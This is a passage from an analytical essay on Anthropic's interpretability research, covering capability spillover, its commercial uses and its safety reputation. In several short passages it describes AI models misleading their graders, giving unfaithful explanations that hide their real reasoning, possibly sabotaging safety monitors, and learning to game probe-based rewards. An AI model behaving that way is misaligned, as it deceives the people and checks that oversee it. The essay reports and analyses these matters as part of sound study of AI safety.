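These repairs could be read as capability spillover inside Anthropic. A model that answers in the right language and stops repeating wrong answers is better at ordinary tasks, and Anthropic found the causes of these problems with tools it had built for safety. Faster repairs could also shorten development. If researchers spend a fifth of a three-month post-training phase tracking down odd behavior, and better tools halve that time, the phase becomes 10% shorter, or about nine days. That is more than half of the 14 days Anthropic has promised to wait before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

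On the other reading, this is the deliberate design Olah hoped for in 2019, when he expected people who understood their models to build safer ones. Engineers who saw only the symptom of the language bug might have trained Claude to answer in the language of the prompt. That could have hidden the fault while the model kept inferring where its users came from. Anthropic's engineers knew the cause, so they could correct the data. Likewise, someone who checked only whether the model had completed its task would have missed the reason to worry about the emptied files.

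Both readings can be true of the same repair. Olah's case depended on the safety benefit outweighing the harm from acceleration, which seems plausible for the documented repairs. Anthropic could probably have found the mismatched languages in its data by other means, so interpretability may have saved only a little time. It is harder to recognize that a model is trying to mislead its grader without examining the model's internals, and if this goes unnoticed, training could reinforce dishonesty in a model that many people will use.

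These cases fall well short of designing a model from an understanding of how it works. The researchers mostly traced a bad behavior to bad data after the behavior had appeared. With Mythos Preview, they struggled to explain the effects of post-training through general mechanisms. Knowing those mechanisms would let them predict the next fault. Their better-informed debugging could make trial and error more productive without replacing it.

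The J-space finding may carry more risk of spillover into capabilities than any of the repairs, because it concerns how models reason through several steps. A designer might try to give a model more of this capacity, as others built new designs around induction heads. There is no evidence yet that anyone has succeeded, but Anthropic has published the method with working code, so outside engineers can try.

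### What Anthropic has disclosed about capability gains

Anthropic has disclosed a good deal about how these tools work and where they fail, but much less about how far they improve Claude as a product. In its accounts of the language bug, it doesn't compare the model before and after a repair, or estimate how long researchers would have needed without the tool. In its account of transcript scanning, it doesn't say how many changes to training resulted. More changes would mean that the scanning contributed more to the product, but also that more information from the independent check had leaked into training.

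The Mythos Preview card discusses the causes of that model's capability gains, which were above the previous trend. Anthropic concluded that the gains came from factors other than AI speeding up its research. Interpretability is one of many possible factors, but the documented repairs give no reason to think it was a major one.

Anthropic could help settle whether its interpretability research does more for safety than for capabilities by logging every change that an interpretability result prompted during a production training run. The log would record the tool used, what researchers altered and any effect on safety tests and ordinary benchmarks. To measure the larger effects, Anthropic could train small models with and without the changes. Publishing the totals would reveal little about how to build a better model, and would let outsiders judge whether the company was limiting its use of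 interpretability in training to preserve it as an independent test, as its chief executive recommends.

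## Interpretability as a selling point, from 2023 to 2026

Customers can benefit from a repair to Claude without knowing that interpretability contributed to it. But Anthropic has also talked about selling the understanding itself, and has said this might do good because other developers will try to understand their own models if doing so is profitable.

The idea goes back to Core Views on AI Safety in 2023, where Anthropic wrote that showing alignment research makes models more valuable "may also be useful for incentivizing AI developers" to make safer models and look for failures. But Anthropic was defending RLHF and similar training methods, and it put interpretability in a different category of research.

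Nearly every company that makes a chatbot adopted RLHF or something close to it because people liked the results, which is an encouraging precedent for interpretability. But RLHF also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which drew money into the race Anthropic worries about. If interpretability spreads because it sells, it could speed up that race in the same way.

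Amodei made the commercial case for interpretability itself in his 2025 essay. Businesses avoid AI in much high-stakes financial and safety-critical work, he wrote, because nobody can fully set limits on what the models do and a few mistakes could be very harmful. In mortgage lending the law is an obstacle too, since lenders have to be able to explain their decisions. Anthropic would therefore try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and any competitor who didn't like this should invest more as well. The passage ends with an exclamation mark and may be half a joke, but the reasoning is worth testing:

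1. Some customers will pay more for a model whose decisions they can explain, or can't legally use any other kind.
2. The company with the best interpretability tools wins those customers.
3. Rivals put more money into interpretability to win them back.
4. The tools that rivals build for customers also help them find dangerous behavior.

The safety benefit depends on the fourth step, and Amodei gives no separate argument for it.

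### What a lender would be buying

US law requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse someone credit. A bank could comply by letting a simple scoring formula make the decision and using Claude only for the paperwork. It could instead ask Claude for its reasons and put them in the refusal letter, or pay for a trace of what happened inside the model.

Asking Claude is by far the cheapest way to get an explanation of its decision, but the explanation may be false. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a wrong hint about a mathematics problem, it wrote plausible steps that hid how it had reached its answer. A rejected loan applicant couldn't spot that in a letter, and a regulator probably couldn't either. Customers may therefore pay for explanations that read well, whether or not they are true, unless regulators start asking for evidence that an explanation matches the model's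 computation. Circuit tracing, as Anthropic described it in 2025, was far too slow for a bank to use for this purpose. Some lenders might also prefer not to trace the computation, because a trace could show that the model was using an applicant's neighborhood as a stand-in for race.

Banks and auditors want interpretability tools that overlap only partly. A bank needs to know why the model refused an applicant, and needs that explanation quickly for every application. It has no particular need to know whether the model would sabotage a safety monitor if it got the chance, though an auditor might. A company that builds interpretability tools for lenders will get better at explaining individual decisions, but may not get much better at detecting whether a model would sabotage a monitor.

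Amodei could have picked a stronger example, such as a business that lets an AI agent work in its computer systems. That business loses money if the agent deletes files or hides a mistake, so it has a selfish reason to pay for something that detects deception. There are many more such customers now than there were in April 2025.

### A unique advantage that everyone should copy

An advantage stays unique only if rivals can't match it, yet the field gets safer only if they can. The conflict shows up in a simple condition. If M is the yearly profit from customers who insist on explanations, n is the number of companies sharing it equally, and C is the yearly cost of matching the best tools, then another company will enter the market as long as

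M ÷ n > C

where n includes the newcomer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M is $600 million. If Anthropic keeps its methods secret and matching them costs $250 million, a second company will enter, because it would earn $300 million. A third would earn only $200 million, so it stays out. If Anthropic publishes everything and the cost falls to $50 million, up to 11 companies can make money and the tools spread widely. But Anthropic's own share drops to about $55 million, which wouldn't repay a research program costing $250 million.

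Anthropic has the strongest commercial reason to do the research if it keeps the results secret, but publishing them does more for everyone else's safety. Amodei seems to want both the commercial advantage and the wider safety benefit. A few sentences before he mentions the unique advantage, he writes that interpretability is more likely to succeed if the whole scientific community works on it.

The conflict is milder in practice than in the example, because much of the work is specific to one model. A sparse autoencoder trained on Claude's activity can't be used to read an OpenAI model. Anthropic can publish a method, as it did with the Jacobian lens, and still be ahead for a while because it has working tools for Claude and people who know how to use them. Rivals have less research to do, but they still have to build their own tools. This temporary lead may be all the advantage Anthropic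 can expect, given how much it has already published.

### What Anthropic has shown and sold

Golden Gate Claude is the best-known case of Anthropic showing interpretability to ordinary users. In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It was a good free research demonstration because people with no technical knowledge could see that a feature could control a model's behavior. Its obvious weakness as a product was that users could already make a chatbot keep talking about a bridge by prompting it.

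The following month, Anthropic invited developers to sign up for limited access to an experimental steering API, which would let them adjust a selection of Claude's features themselves. This was a research preview, and Anthropic didn't intend it for use in customers' products. There is no clear evidence that a paid version followed, though Anthropic could offer such access to large customers under private contracts.

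Lindsey describes the interpretability team's current priorities as catching misbehavior that models don't put into words, tracing its causes, and doing basic research into how models think and generalize. All of this would be useful to a business that relies on agents, but Lindsey presents it as safety work, and nothing in it suggests a product for lenders.

Interpretability may be worth more to Anthropic in uses that customers never see. In January 2026, its researchers described Constitutional Classifiers++, a new system of filters against jailbreaks. The system includes linear probes that run while Claude handles a request. The researchers reported that it used about a fortieth of the computation of the design they compared it with, and refused only 0.05% of production traffic. Customers benefit from a filter that seldom interrupts them, and Anthropic saves money on a safeguard it would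 want anyway. This is probably the clearest case of interpretability paying for itself, though a linear probe involves very little reverse-engineering.

### What investors hear

Interpretability has appeared in Anthropic's messages to investors since at least March 2025, when the company announced a $3.5 billion funding round. Its planned uses for the money included new AI systems, more computing power, and deeper research in mechanistic interpretability and alignment. According to longform.social, it gave a similar list for the $65 billion it raised in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed to sell shares to the public, on a web page that described the company as working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable AI systems".

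An investor can't tell from that stock phrase whether interpretability makes any money. On its cover, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document for its share offering, bases the case for safety on the company's legal structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh stockholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect a majority of the board.

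In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the filing downplayed both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He believed the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible. He also described its core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves its own successors, and noted Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

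That plan matters because money from an interpretability product wouldn't stay with the interpretability team. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If a tool for explaining decisions earned $1 billion a year and Anthropic put a tenth of that back into interpretability, the extra $100 million might make a large difference to the team. The other $900 million would mostly support a company trying to automate AI research.

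Still, $1 billion is only about 1.5% of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, far more than a product like this would bring in, so the direct acceleration would probably be slight. The funding argument for selling interpretability is also weak, because Anthropic doesn't need revenue from mortgage lenders to pay for its safety research.

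### Goodfire sells what Anthropic only tried out

In his essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was also "investing in interpretability startups". Its investment in Goodfire became public that month. Goodfire raised $50 million, of which Anthropic reportedly contributed $1 million. In the funding announcement, Amodei said that mechanistic interpretability was among the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. He also thanked Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, in the essay for comments on a draft.

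Goodfire was already selling steering through its first product, Ember, which gave customers access to the features of open models so that they could change how those models behaved. It later worked with the Japanese technology company Rakuten on using a model's internal activity to detect personal information in text, a routine business problem very different from detecting hidden goals. These examples are small, but they show that some customers will pay for interpretability, which is the first step of Amodei's argument.

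Since then Goodfire has moved from inspecting models towards designing them. Its plan to replace "guess-and-check" training, published in 2026, is close to the deliberate design Olah hoped for in 2019. The company tested part of the plan in "Features as Rewards", training a 12-billion-parameter Google model to make fewer things up. Its researchers built probes that use the model's internal activity to detect when it is likely to be stating something false, and used the readings as a reward in reinforcement learning. They reported that the trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate and did about as well as before on standard tests.

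Many customers would pay for this safety improvement, but it is also the practice Amodei warned against in the essay that advertised his investments. Goodfire's researchers took the readings from a frozen copy of the model, which training can't alter, to keep the model being trained from simply learning to produce good readings. That model could still learn to write falsehoods that the copy doesn't flag. The experiment used a small open model, so it doesn't break Amodei's rule, but Goodfire's business depends on customers eventually using such methods on important models.

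Anthropic's stake in Goodfire is too small to make it responsible for what Goodfire does, but the investment helped a company whose goals now include using interpretability to build better models. If Anthropic tracks spillover from interpretability to capabilities, it should count this investment.

### Did rivals invest more?

The big AI companies don't appear to publish what they spend on interpretability, so the evidence comes from their research and their deals. Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were both working on interpretability before Amodei's challenge. OpenAI reported finding 16 million features in GPT-4 in June 2024, and DeepMind released hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its open models a month later. In December 2025, DeepMind released a much larger set of tools for a newer family of models. The same month, its team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*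 why it was putting practical problems ahead of full reverse-engineering. Google gave both sets of tools away, so neither release suggests that it was seeking customers who need explanations.

The most striking sign of demand came in November 2026, when The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken several times with Goodfire. Investors had valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February, so a price above $5 billion would have more than quadrupled its valuation within the year. The report describes exploratory talks and no completed purchase.

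OpenAI's reason seems to have been different from the one Amodei had offered. The talks took place as its staff "scrambled to understand how its AI caused security breaches", according to The Information. If that was the motive, OpenAI became more interested because its models had done something alarming that it couldn't explain, not because customers such as banks had switched to Claude. That gives some hope that companies will pay for interpretability when they need it, but they may wait for an accident first.

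The talks also show how an acquisition could undo some of the benefit of investing in Goodfire, which can work with many companies and publishes much of its research. If a single developer bought it, that developer's spending on interpretability would jump, but the rest of the field might get less from Goodfire's work. Anthropic, as a shareholder, would have profited from a sale that helped its closest competitor.

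Altman was especially interested in Nick Cammarata's work at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata's essay arguing that individual neurons are mostly readable had drawn praise and sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay gave readers an unrealistic impression of the field. Cammarata may turn out to be right, but an interpretability company can become more valuable as soon as an exciting claim attracts a buyer, well before anyone knows whether the claim makes models safer.

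### A reputation for safety

Anthropic had faced a version of this criticism two years earlier. In the same week as Golden Gate Claude, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published reflections on the autoencoder research behind it. He had written down beforehand what he expected Anthropic's next paper to achieve, and he found the experiments brilliant but the results short of his expectations. The researchers had shown that features had recognizable meanings and that changing them changed the model's behavior. They hadn't shown that the method beat simpler ones at a task safety engineers need done, such as removing a harmful behavior without damaging the model. Casper had begun to worry that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's approach to interpretability better than practical safety work did.

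Anthropic had been fairly open about those gaps. In its summary of the research for general readers, the company said that the features were a small subset of the concepts in the model, and that finding all of them with the same technique would take far more computation than training the model had. It also said that researchers still had to show that the safety-related features could make models safer. Anthropic thus acknowledged much of Casper's technical point, and a company trying to mislead people would be unlikely to put the main objection in its own announcement.

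Even when researchers state the limits of their work, others can oversimplify the results. In evidence to a House of Lords inquiry that reported in February 2024, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had resolved the problem of AI models being black boxes. Nobody at Anthropic had made such a claim, but a firm that opposed strict AI regulation could use the general impression of progress to argue that one reason for regulation no longer applied. If enough legislators believed this, good and honest interpretability research could make the world less safe without speeding up AI.

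Casper's suspicion looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because Anthropic has since used interpretability in real audits and reported unfavorable results. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview says the early internal review missed the model's worst behaviors. A company interested only in its image could have left that out. But Casper was right to demand comparisons with simpler methods. When researchers made them on AuditBench, prompting tools usually did better than interpretability tools.

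Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's choice of what to publish. Amodei admitted this in September 2026 while arguing for outside evaluators who work inside the company, writing of its long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, concluded that a report's length is no indication of its completeness. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to go ahead with the outside evaluators even if no rival does.

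Those evaluators would be especially useful for interpretability. Lindsey lists clearly explaining the causes of misbehavior to the public among the growing needs the team is trying to meet. When a Claude model does something alarming, the public's best account of what it was "thinking" therefore comes from the company that sells it. Anthropic benefits much more from a finding that the model made an innocent mistake than from a finding that it meant to deceive. Both can be hard to establish from internal activity, as the conflicting results from different tools in the Mythos Preview audit showed. Other researchers can't repeat the analysis without access to the model's internals. An evaluator with that access could rerun the analysis with different tools and publish any disagreement.
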